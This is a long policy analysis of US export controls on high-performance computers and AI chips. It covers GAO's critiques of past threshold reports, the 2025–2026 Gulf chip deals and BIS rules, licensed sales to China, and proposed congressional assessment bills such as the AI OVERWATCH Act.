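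The Commerce Department could have formally studied foreign availability, but instead it met with other agencies and companies and looked at manufacturers' websites. Its officials first explained that the industry had made its case informally, and senior officials later cited a lack of resources. The department's records show that in 2001 it received only 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them, including six for China. These figures suggest that the industry was losing few sales because of the old threshold, but also that licensing rarely blocked an export.

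The administration said little in the report about what a foreign military could do with the newly decontrolled computers. The Defense Department told GAO that machines at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of its own computing needs, and GAO thought this called for a proper assessment of the security effects. But the 98 percent includes work that machines below the old threshold could already do. Since computers at 85,000 MTOPS could run 190 of the 194 applications in the 1998 study, the increase may have made few new kinds of military work possible. The administration could have made that argument in its report, but it would still have had to consider speed, because the Defense officials who prepared the report told GAO that more powerful machines solve the same problems faster.

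On security, the administration wrote that the computers would have little or no value to countries without the knowledge and experience to use them. It did not discuss Russia and China, although it had acknowledged in its 2000 reports that both had the necessary expertise. A 2001 study by the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency had concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be significantly useful to China's weapons designers.

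GAO also criticized the omission of some information the law did not require. One omitted fact was that more than 700 checks on how Chinese buyers were using American computers had not been completed. Another was that the United States had acted without the agreement of its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates controls on dual-use goods. The other members kept their threshold at 28,000 MTOPS.

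### The executive's reply

GAO recommended that the Commerce, Defense and State Departments comply with existing laws and fully assess foreign availability, military significance and the effect on national security.

The Commerce Department disagreed with GAO's findings. It said the administration had conducted a thorough review, and that computing power was widely available even if the Itanium servers had sold more slowly than expected. It left the questions about military use to the Defense Department. Defense did not address the findings and wrote only that it was conducting a study consistent with GAO's recommendation.

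The State Department gave a more substantial reply. It accepted that the analysis had gaps, but argued that clusters had made high-performance computers impossible to control effectively. It said clusters could do the same work in the vast majority of applications, and that weapons designers could manage with uncontrolled machines, though perhaps slightly more slowly. GAO answered that the President's report had not used this argument to justify the increase. A Defense Department study of October 2001 had also found that clusters did not match the overall performance of American stand-alone systems, and had advised against using them as a reason to lift controls on all classes of high-performance computers.

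The State Department may have been right about where the technology was heading. But Congress had received a forecast about one type of server, and it learned of the stronger argument and the evidence against it only when GAO published its review. Because the departments had ignored similar recommendations before, GAO suggested that Congress require full compliance before any further change. GAO later marked this suggestion "Closed – Not Implemented".

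### What the duty achieved

GAO recorded no case in which a President dropped, reduced or postponed a threshold increase because of what a report contained. When GAO closed its suggestion to Congress, it concluded that the executive branch had changed the thresholds several times without adequate justification.

The notification system had more visible results than the reports. Between February 1998 and September 2000, companies completed 3,764 notifications, and the Commerce Department told them to apply for a license in 204 cases. It approved 39 of those applications with conditions, denied 12 and returned 153 without approval, according to Westin. Some of the returned applications were incomplete, so the figures do not show how many dangerous sales the system stopped. The waiting period delayed increases in the notification level, which kept these checks in place longer. But from March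 20, 2001, the notification and licensing levels were the same, which ended routine advance review of sales below the licensing level.

The shorter waiting period also made GAO's reviews less useful. Under the 180-day rule, GAO published its findings on the July 1999 and August 2000 reports before the new notification levels took effect. After Congress cut the wait to 60 days, Westin testified on the January 2001 report five days before the levels changed. GAO's review of the 190,000 level came out in August 2002, five months after that level took effect.

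Congress had encountered similar problems with arms control impact statements, which it began requiring in 1975. Agencies seeking money for nuclear weapons programs and certain other large military programs had to include an analysis of each program's effect on arms control policy and negotiations. Critics complained that in the early statements, agencies often asserted that a program was consistent with arms control policy without examining how other countries might respond. They also complained that the first statements, in 1976, arrived too late to influence that year's defense budget decisions.

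GAO's reviews of the computer reports contributed to one improvement. GAO had recommended that a panel of experts consider the weaknesses of the controls, and the Commerce Department convened one in 2004. The panel agreed to replace MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which is expressed in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second, adjusted for processor type). The President adopted the new measure in February 2006, with a threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops.

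The justification for that threshold had familiar faults, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Of the 29 computers the Commerce Department had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a license or conditions, and the administration did not tell Congress this. The Defense Department said listing every potential military use was impractical because there were so many and computing changed so quickly. Its officials thought a strategic assessment of selected uses would be more helpful. That was a reasonable criticism of the law, but the administration neither provided such an assessment nor asked Congress to change the requirement.

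Clinton recommended repealing the requirement in January 2001, but the House rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Presidents continued to send reports, including one on February 7, 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and another on June 1, 2016, according to the bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

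In June 2017 the White House delegated the reports to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department also licenses the exports. The U.S. Code prints the reporting duty as a note under a section of export law. Congress repealed that section in 2018, but the note remains. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department still sends reports. The duty concerns notification levels for whole computers, while separate rules set the thresholds for AI chips.

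## The Gulf AI chip deals and the rules for large exports

In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to supply American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The plan for the Emirates involved 500,000 chips a year. The Commerce Department licensed a much smaller quantity that November, and in July 2026 BIS let selected buyers in the Emirates import chips without a license. The public knows who those buyers are, but the US government has disclosed much less about how they must protect the chips and whom they may serve.

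### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration meant to control exports on this scale with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, days before the change of government. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes it as a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries. Close allies could buy freely, while countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Most others, including the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, faced a ceiling, which the Biden White House put at the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips per country. A government could double its ceiling by signing an arrangement to align its export controls and technology security with US policy, and companies that met high security standards could apply for larger allowances of their own.

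BIS wanted the most advanced chips to go to companies and countries "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A government that wanted more chips would have known roughly what it had to promise. But the ceiling was crude, because it gave more than 100 countries the same starting allowance regardless of what American officials knew about smuggling through each one. The industry and US partners protested.

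Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025. On May 13, while Trump was touring the Gulf, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

BIS took another 18 months to repeal the rule formally, and in the meantime enforced only part of the rule. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and it kept requiring chip licenses for three of them, D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and both the Emirates and Saudi Arabia were in it. A company based in a D:5 country or in Macau also needed a license wherever it took delivery. Exporters were unsure whether this requirement had survived, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that it had (Holland & Knight, 2026).

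### What the deals promised and what the United States licensed

The main Emirati buyer is G42, a technology group that the country's national security adviser controls. The main Saudi buyer is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. The figures for their deals range from ambitions to firm permissions.

| Date | Deal or decision | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | AI campus in Abu Dhabi, led by G42 | 5 gigawatts | Announced |
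| May 2025 | Chip imports to the Emirates, 20 percent for G42 and the rest for US operators | 500,000 a year | Reported as a preliminary agreement |
| May 2025 | Humain data centers with Nvidia chips | Up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with 18,000 chips | Announced |
| November 2025 | Sales to G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips | Licensed |
| July 2026 | Sales to listed buyers in the Emirates | No limit in the rule | Permitted without a license |
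| October 2026 | Expansion of Humain's deal with Nvidia | 84 megawatts | Announced |

According to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, the Emirati deal would give 100,000 chips a year to G42 and 400,000 to American companies running data centers in the Emirates. In one year, G42 alone would receive twice the basic allowance that the Diffusion Rule had set for the whole country through 2027.

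Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research group, wrote in January 2026 that one gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, the Abu Dhabi campus would hold about 2.5 million chips, or five years of imports at the planned pace. The 35,000 chips licensed in November 2025 would use about 70 megawatts, 1.4 percent of the campus's capacity. The number licensed is uncertain, because Soliman wrote that the approval allowed "both companies" to buy up to 35,000 chips, which could mean 35,000 each, but then referred to an initial sale of 35,000. He thought the decision mattered mainly as a precedent, because it created the legal mechanism for much larger sales.

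Humain's October expansion would take around 42,000 chips by the same estimate. Of its 84 megawatts, 50 are for an American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), but the customer's name is not public. The customer's nationality offers some reassurance, although an American cloud company could rent the chips to clients in other countries.

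None of these figures shows how many chips are running in the Gulf, because announcements describe plans and licenses set only the maximum that may be exported.

### License-free chips for named buyers

BIS changed its export rules for the Emirates in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), effective July 10. It removed the country from the groups for missile, chemical and biological concerns and added it to group A:5, whose members can receive many sensitive goods without individual licenses. Most members are NATO countries and other allies. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the Emirates would be the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which supplier countries coordinate their controls.

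Since BIS was enforcing the chip license requirement mainly for the D groups, this move alone would have exempted nearly every buyer in the Emirates. But BIS kept the requirement and exempted only the buyers on a list. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* points out that press reports describing chips as license-free for the whole country were therefore wrong. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) likewise calls the new system "entity-specific".

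The list includes Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries. The government agencies include the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.

BIS has therefore approved a foreign military as a buyer of AI chips, whereas 123 agreements rule out military use. It had reason to, since the Emirates are a formal US defense partner and had helped in the strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. But a chip-deal assessment could not simply apply the nuclear test of peaceful use, and would have to cover which armed forces might benefit and how.

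The approval of G42 and Core42 lapses on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS wrote that if the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. It did not explain what becoming a US company would involve. New owners would address concerns about who controls G42 more directly than a new US headquarters, which would do little if the owner stayed the same.

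Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The rule gives no role to the Defense and Energy Departments, which can review ordinary license applications, or to the intelligence agencies. The State Department's 2010 procedures gave other agencies about 30 days just to review the documents for a nuclear agreement.

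BIS also promised to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, and gave no reason for singling it out. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks. The investment does not prove that MGX received a favor, but a published explanation would have let outsiders check whether BIS had a security or commercial reason for the promise.

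The rule took effect immediately, without public comment, whereas the nuclear agreement that Saudi Arabia signed the same month had to go through congressional review. BIS quantified only the rule's effect on paperwork. It expected about 50 fewer license applications a year, which would save 25 hours of work and $950.

### The withdrawn draft and the rule of November 2026

According to press reports, the administration was considering a more general rule earlier in 2026. Under the draft, orders of about 200,000 chips would have required security commitments between the buyer's government and the United States. Soliman estimates that this many chips would fill a 400-megawatt data center. The draft was closer to the structure of a 123 agreement than any other recent American proposal for chip exports, because one government would have made promises to another before the chips were shipped.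 The administration withdrew the draft.

BIS has not issued another general rule for very large orders. The July rule covers only the Emirates. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which BIS issued in November, regulates exports according to where the chips go and who uses them, and it formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule.

It was written outside the agency that enforces it. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS announced that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. (Following an executive order, BIS now uses "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence".)

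The rule closes much of a long-standing gap. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that the export regulations did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore lawfully rent the same chip in a third country.

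An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center supplying a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is based there. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The score is theoretical, like the old MTOPS rating for computers. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

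The control continues to apply after delivery, so if a data center later starts serving such customers above the threshold, its owner or operator then needs a license. Data centers that were already doing so must obtain one by February 17, 2027 (90 days after November 19), or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's lawyers think some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements could be challenged. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat.

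The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that are networked to work as one. A Chinese company could apparently stay below it by renting from several unconnected data centers. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for running a finished model for many separate users.

BIS also began requiring licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

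Together, the two rules of 2026 produce the following system. (BIS judges applications for China itself under a separate policy, which it changed in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).)

| Buyer or use | Does the exporter need a license? |
|---|---|
| A company in most allied countries | No |
| A listed buyer in the Emirates | No |
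| Any other buyer in the Emirates | Yes |
| Humain or another Saudi buyer | Yes, because Saudi Arabia remains in group D:4 |
| A buyer in one of the five countries added in November | Yes, except for US companies that qualify |
| A company with a parent in China, wherever it operates | Yes |
| A data center anywhere that serves such companies above the threshold | Yes |

The last two requirements override the exemptions above. BIS wrote in July that its list did not remove the separate restrictions on particular users and uses, and in November it added the remote access control to those restrictions. G42 therefore doesn't need a license to import chips, unless they are for supplying Chinese companies above the threshold.

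For most allied countries, the size of an order does not affect whether it needs a license. A German company could order 200,000 chips without one as long as none of the restrictions on users and uses applied. The withdrawn draft would have involved the U.S. and German governments in an order that large.

### The security terms that remain unpublished

The Commerce Department approved the November 2025 sales on the condition that G42 and Humain meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but it did not publish the requirements. Soliman called this a "vague mandate" in his Middle East Institute memo and urged the government to make the terms public. He wanted standards covering the physical security of data centers, cybersecurity and the leakage of technology to restricted countries.

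He supports the deals, and his reasons were mainly commercial. Chipmakers and data center companies would invest more confidently if they knew what the government expected, and every partner would have to meet the same standard. Publishing the terms would also let outsiders judge whether they were strict enough.

Some details should stay secret, such as the layout of a data center or the methods investigators use to find smuggled chips. But the government could reveal whether American inspectors may enter the buildings, how often the companies report and what happens if chips go missing. A foreign intelligence service would learn little useful from those answers. The United States and Saudi Arabia have published the equivalent terms for nuclear sites, including how many hours' notice inspectors must give.

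The secrecy matters most for remote access. In November 2025 the export regulations did not yet stop a data center in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh from renting its chips to a Chinese company. Only the license conditions or a separate agreement could have done so, and the public does not know whether either did. The new rule reduces the problem from November 2026 onward, but it sets only a worldwide minimum. The conditions for G42 and Humain may be stricter, or may deal mostly with guarding the hardware.

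The security requirements of 2025 came with licenses, which G42 no longer needs under the July rule. BIS did not explain whether the requirements still apply to the chips G42 buys under the new system, and it listed no security conditions for those chips in the rule. It did refer to the technology framework that the two governments signed in May 2025, which may contain some. The announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), mentions only one of the framework's commitments specifically, a promise by the Emirates to match their investments at home with investments in American data centers.

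The government has also published little about the buyers' ties to China. According to Lawfare, G42 has drawn scrutiny for alleged links to Chinese military and intelligence services. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms such as ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in 2024, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42. But control of those stakes later passed to an investment vehicle under the same national security adviser as G42. In Saudi Arabia, the venture capital arm of the state oil company, Aramco, joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese AI company Zhipu in 2024. Both governments have used Chinese cloud providers, Tencent in the Emirates and Huawei in Saudi Arabia.

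None of this shows that American chips have reached China. Many governments buy Chinese cloud services, and selling the ByteDance stake may have been a sincere response to American pressure even if another Emirati fund ended up with it. But an assessment would have to weigh these facts, and BIS did not discuss them. In the background section of the July rule, BIS named Iran, Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis as threats that the Emirates had helped to counter, but did not mention China. The State Department was more open in its nuclear statements on Russia and Saudi Arabia, recording awkward facts about each partner even while recommending approval.

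BIS has described some of its reasoning. It called the Emirates a regional leader in trade controls and noted that it keeps export control staff there to watch for diversion. It did not report how many shipments its staff had checked or how many diversions they had found. It also acknowledged that the country is a shipping hub through which smuggling networks might try to move goods.

The July rule provides for a "case-by-case assessment" of commercial companies that apply in the future to receive military and other sensitive goods without individual licenses. The assessment includes their record of following the rules. BIS did not report having made such an assessment of G42 or Core42, which it approved for chips but not for those other goods. Officials presumably examined both companies in some form before the approvals, but the public record does not show who did so or what they concluded.

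In November BIS judged that the five newly restricted countries posed an "unacceptable risk of diversion", which implies that it had somehow compared countries. The Gulf states' absence from that list does not show that BIS considers them safe, because BIS was adding license requirements for countries that did not already have them, and it had separate arrangements in place for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

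### Selling widely or holding chips back

Supporters of the deals see them as a way to keep partners using American technology. A country that builds its data centers around Nvidia chips will tend to use American software and cloud services, and its engineers will learn to work with them. Soliman argues that the United States has to expand the computing power available to it and its partners faster than China can. He considers the Gulf the main place to do this and says American companies can serve customers in Asia and Africa from there.

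Critics worry about moving so much computing power to countries that are neither treaty allies nor committed to the American side against China. Besides diversion and remote access, Lawfare lists the theft of American intellectual property and the misuse of advanced models as risks. Some of these risks are harder to prevent abroad. If US officials suspect wrongdoing at a data center in Texas, they can get a warrant, but in Abu Dhabi they depend on the cooperation of a government whose national security adviser controls the largest local buyer.

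The two sides also disagree about what the United States gives up at home under the deals, and the answer depends on what is in short supply. If chipmakers cannot meet demand, each chip sent to the Gulf leaves one fewer for American data centers. If electricity is the bottleneck, chips may be put into use sooner in the Gulf than in the United States, which would increase the total number running. BIS wrote that the Emirati exemptions would not compromise the American buildout, and the promised matching investments are meant to support that claim. But the money would help only if American data centers lacked funding or power that money could buy. It would not by itself produce more chips. BIS did not publish an analysis of which constraint matters most.

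The argument about competitors is weaker for chips than for reactors, which Saudi Arabia could buy from several other countries. According to Lawfare, only the United States can supply advanced chips at scale, because controls on chipmaking equipment limit the number and quality of chips Chinese firms can make. Gulf buyers would therefore have had few alternatives if Washington had demanded more. Lawfare suggests several demands Washington could make, such as limits on investment in Chinese chip and AI companies and the replacement of Chinese cloud services in government systems.

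Chips also give the seller more lasting influence than a reactor does. A reactor runs for decades, and the seller cannot take back the knowledge that comes with it. AI chips are soon surpassed by a new generation, so a buyer that breaks its promises risks losing access to the next one. This favors selling in stages, with each delivery depending on whether the buyer has kept its promises. The licenses of November 2025 could have worked that way. The July rule keeps some of this leverage over G42 through the April 2027 deadline, but it sets no similar date for the Emirati government or the American companies.

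Soliman points out that the chips' short life is also a reason to avoid delay, since a six-month review would use up a good part of the time in which they are most valuable. He asks for a fixed timetable between approval and delivery. Any written assessment would have to fit into that timetable, or officials would have to prepare most of it before a buyer placed an order.

Reserving 80 percent of the Emirati chips for American operators reduces the risk of diversion. Microsoft or Amazon would have a great deal to lose if its servers turned up in China, and American courts can reach its executives. The reservation does less to limit risks from remote access, because these companies routinely rent computing power to customers abroad. Under the November rule, they must find out who ultimately owns each large customer, and BIS will depend heavily on their records to check whether they have.

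## AI chip sales to China and the assessments proposed in Congress

In January 2026, the Trump administration created a legal route for selling advanced AI chips to China if the seller vouches for the buyer. Congress responded with bills that would require the government to vouch for the buyer in writing before approving a sale. The most detailed bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would require more analysis than the Atomic Energy Act requires for a nuclear agreement. But it would apply to China and other adversaries rather than to partners like the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate bill does not require a public version of the analysis.

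### What a seller must certify

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip and similar products, with a 25 percent payment to the US government. Five weeks later, BIS stopped presuming it would deny applications to export such chips to China and began reviewing them case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The new policy covers the H200, AMD's MI325X and other chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Those limits exclude the best chips in Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

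The law firm Covington (2026) lists nine requirements for an application to export chips to China. Several protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that the chip is already on sale in the United States, that supplies are large enough to avoid delaying US orders, and that production for China will not take factory capacity from US customers. The combined processing performance of the chips sent to China cannot exceed half that of the identical chips the exporter has shipped to US customers to date. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, or a sample of them, before they go to China.

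The remaining requirements concern the buyer. The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and that no military user will get remote access to them. It must describe the buyer's physical security and show that the buyer screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must name the intended remote users from China, Russia and six other jurisdictions. It must also certify that the buyer will not transfer model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, to anyone the license does not cover. BIS has not published comparable terms for the Gulf buyers.

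Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, estimated that the cap would allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. If Chinese companies bought that many in a year, their new supply would be about three times what domestic factories alone could provide. The cap depends on American sales, so it would rise with them even if Chinese buyers were breaking the rules.

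### Whether anyone can check the promises

Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, found "significant verification challenges" in the certifications. A buyer can move chips after they reach China, and the most likely buyers have documented relationships with the Chinese military. The Defense Department lists Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, as a "Chinese Military Company". Khawam reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that no policy could allow these sales, be enforceable and protect national security, and that he wanted a ban on all AI chip exports to China.

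The administration answered that the conditions were strict. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" detailed license terms. Kessler did not explain in his announcement how BIS would check on a buyer inside China.

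Nvidia's experience in Southeast Asia suggests how hard that would be. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers. According to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Huang said Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine some of the boxes, but he still believed it had not diverted chips to China. The inspections led Nvidia to cut off the customer but did not settle what had happened to the chips, and an American company would probably see less in China than in Southeast Asia.

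The rule also lets the company applying for a license describe the risk. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Huang whether Nvidia's applications had accurately described the danger of Chinese military access. He defended the company's position that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. That may be right, but Nvidia earns money if BIS accepts the argument, and export law generally keeps the applications confidential.

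The safeguards have had little testing in practice. David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, told the same committee in June that China had not received any H200s as of April (Feith 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). The Chinese government had reportedly told companies that it would approve imports only in special cases, such as for research institutions. Nvidia had stopped selling the chip under license by December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026).

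Many chips have reached China without a license, so even a perfect review of license applications would have missed them. Feith cited an independent estimate that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power.

### What the Senate bill would require

The Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jim Banks of Indiana and including Warren. It would ban exports of the most powerful chips to "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia) and set conditions for exports of the next tier, which includes the H200. The Secretary of State could add other countries that are under a US arms embargo.

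At least 30 days before approving a license for the next tier, BIS would have to send the application and the proposed license to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking Committees. The package would list the buyer, the number of chips and every license condition. It would also include four certifications, the analyses supporting them and a separate technical assessment.

The certification on military use is the strictest. BIS would have to certify that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, even indirectly. It would also have to certify that the US government has no information to the contrary, and explain how the license conditions support its conclusion. If a country's laws require companies to help its security services, as China's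 do, BIS would have to show how the conditions deal with those laws.

Few large Chinese technology companies could pass this test. BIS could hardly certify that the government has no such information about Tencent while the Defense Department lists it as a military company. Many others would probably fail because the test includes the word "indirectly". In 2015 Thomas Countryman would not give an absolute certification about Chinese missile sales, and an official who took the chip certification equally seriously would usually have to refuse the license. A less careful official might sign it as a formality, and the "no information" clause means little unless someone has searched thoroughly. GAO found in 2010 that one intelligence office had not read one of the annexes on Russia.

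The other three certifications concern the United States. BIS would have to certify that the sale will not harm the defense industrial base (including the supply of chips and memory to American buyers), national security in general, or the American lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power. Read literally, the last requirement rules out almost any sale, because every exported chip adds to the other country's total. A looser reading would rule out very little, because a license for 5,000 chips barely changes the balance. BIS could approve 100 such licenses, each with an honest certification, and so allow the sale of 500,000 chips to China. The bill does not expressly require BIS to add up past sales.

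The requirement to submit the "underlying analyses" would help with both problems. A committee could see whether BIS had counted earlier licenses and what it had assumed about American supply. The reports on computer exports did not give Congress this kind of information.

The technical assessment would cover how the sale affects American leadership in AI models, cloud services and chips, including market share. It would include an alternative assessment by the Director of National Intelligence "if applicable". The bill does not specify who decides whether one is applicable. The provision would still give the intelligence agencies a formal way to disagree about the sale itself. The State Department declined to add a similar provision to its nuclear procedures.

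The bill would also require a broader document called the American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy. BIS would have to refuse all licenses for these chips until two weeks after the committees received it. Among other things, the strategy would have to include a determination of whether China would slow its own chip development if it could buy American chips. The administration's case for selling depends heavily on the answer. Since the bill sets no deadline for the strategy, an administration that wanted to sell would have a reason to write it quickly, much as officials hurried the Russia statement in 2008 because of the calendar.

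### How the bill compares with the nuclear duty

| | Nuclear assessment statement | AI OVERWATCH Act, Senate bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An agreement with a partner, often lasting 30 years | Each license for a buyer in, or owned from, a country of concern |
| Author | The State Department, which negotiates the agreement | BIS, which issues the license, in coordination with other agencies |
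| Military use | Whether controls and assurances are adequate to ensure US help does not serve a military purpose | Certification that the buyer has not supported, does not support and will not support military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities |
| Wider effects | None required | US supply, computing lead, national security and market share |
| Evidence | Analysis of the nine criteria; no set method for judging adequacy | Analyses supporting every certification |
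| Intelligence | Classified annex, plus the Director's addendum on export controls | Alternative assessment by the Director, if applicable |
| Recipients | The President, then Congress | Two committees |
| Public version | Must be unclassified; Congress customarily prints it | None required |
| Time for review | 90 days of continuous session | 30 days, or 60 for submissions in summer |
| Special procedure to block | Yes | None |

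In principle, the bill would have produced better analysis than some of the nuclear statements did. The State Department found the controls on Russia adequate in one sentence, but a BIS official would have had to attach the reasoning. Reviewing each license would also have let officials learn from earlier sales, while Congress may see a nuclear statement only once in three decades.

Both duties share a weakness, because each has an agency assess a decision it wants to make. Secrecy makes this weakness harder to correct in the case of chips. The government published the Saudi inspection terms, so the public could compare them with the Additional Protocol. Under the Senate bill, outsiders might not even learn that BIS had submitted a certification. The bill does not classify the documents or require an unclassified version, so publication would depend on the committees and on confidentiality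 rules.

The bill also doesn't cover the Gulf deals. Chip sales to a Chinese-owned data center in Abu Dhabi would need a certified license, but sales to G42 would not. The bill would loosen controls for countries outside the embargoed group by exempting "trusted" American companies from licensing if they kept control of the chips. These companies would have to meet security standards, screen their customers, keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and undergo yearly audits or attestations. BIS would have to consult the public on those standards, but it would not have to assess the country where the chips went.

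### The House version and arms sales

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the original AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) described it as demanding oversight like that for arms sales. His committee approved a revised version on January 21 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. The revised bill gave Congress the same 30 days' notice as the Senate bill, but also let it block the sale during that time by passing a joint resolution.

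The proposed review of AI chip sales is modeled on the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Under that law, the government must notify Congress 30 days before approving a major arms sale, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. Congress can block the sale by joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution, as with a nuclear agreement. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, counts about 300 such resolutions since the process began, none of which blocked a sale.

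He argues that the more important oversight happens before the formal notice. The State Department usually tells the committees about a proposed sale in confidence 20 to 40 days before that notice. Staff can ask for classified briefings and question the choice of buyer. If a committee's chairman or senior opposition member objects, the Department generally waits until they have resolved the objection. Congress therefore has influence while the terms can still change, unlike with the Saudi agreement, which was already finished when Congress received it.

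But no statute requires the Department to respect these objections. In February 2025 the administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite an objection. The informal system lasts because both branches usually benefit from it, and Khawam doubts that it would develop for chips under an administration that opposes the bill. Without it, members would have 30 days to judge a complicated sale from documents they were seeing for the first time. The Senate bill's certifications would help them judge the sale. The bill contains no special procedure for acting on what they found, though Congress could still pass an ordinary law.

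A House bill by two Democrats, Ami Bera and Raja Krishnamoorthi, would allow sales of advanced chips to China only if both the executive branch and Congress approved them after a national security review, according to *Rep. Bera Introduces Legislation to Require Congressional Approval*, from Bera's office. The two wrote the bill after Trump said he was open to selling China a downgraded Blackwell chip. Krishnamoorthi said the government would have to prove that an export served national security. The Atomic Energy Act also requires congressional approval for agreements that the President exempts from one of the nine criteria. Requiring approval for chip sales would give the assessment real force, because Congress could reject a sale if the assessment was unconvincing. But a harmless sale could also be blocked because Congress had no time to vote on it.

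### The Chip Security Act's assessments

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling, so it would also apply to exports to friendly countries. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered a version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require, within a year of enactment, a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be an on-site inventory, a regular attestation by a reliable company, or software that checks a chip's location by measuring its contact with a trusted server. The amendment would not oblige the Commerce Department to require a switch that disables the chip or a location check that needs hardware changes.

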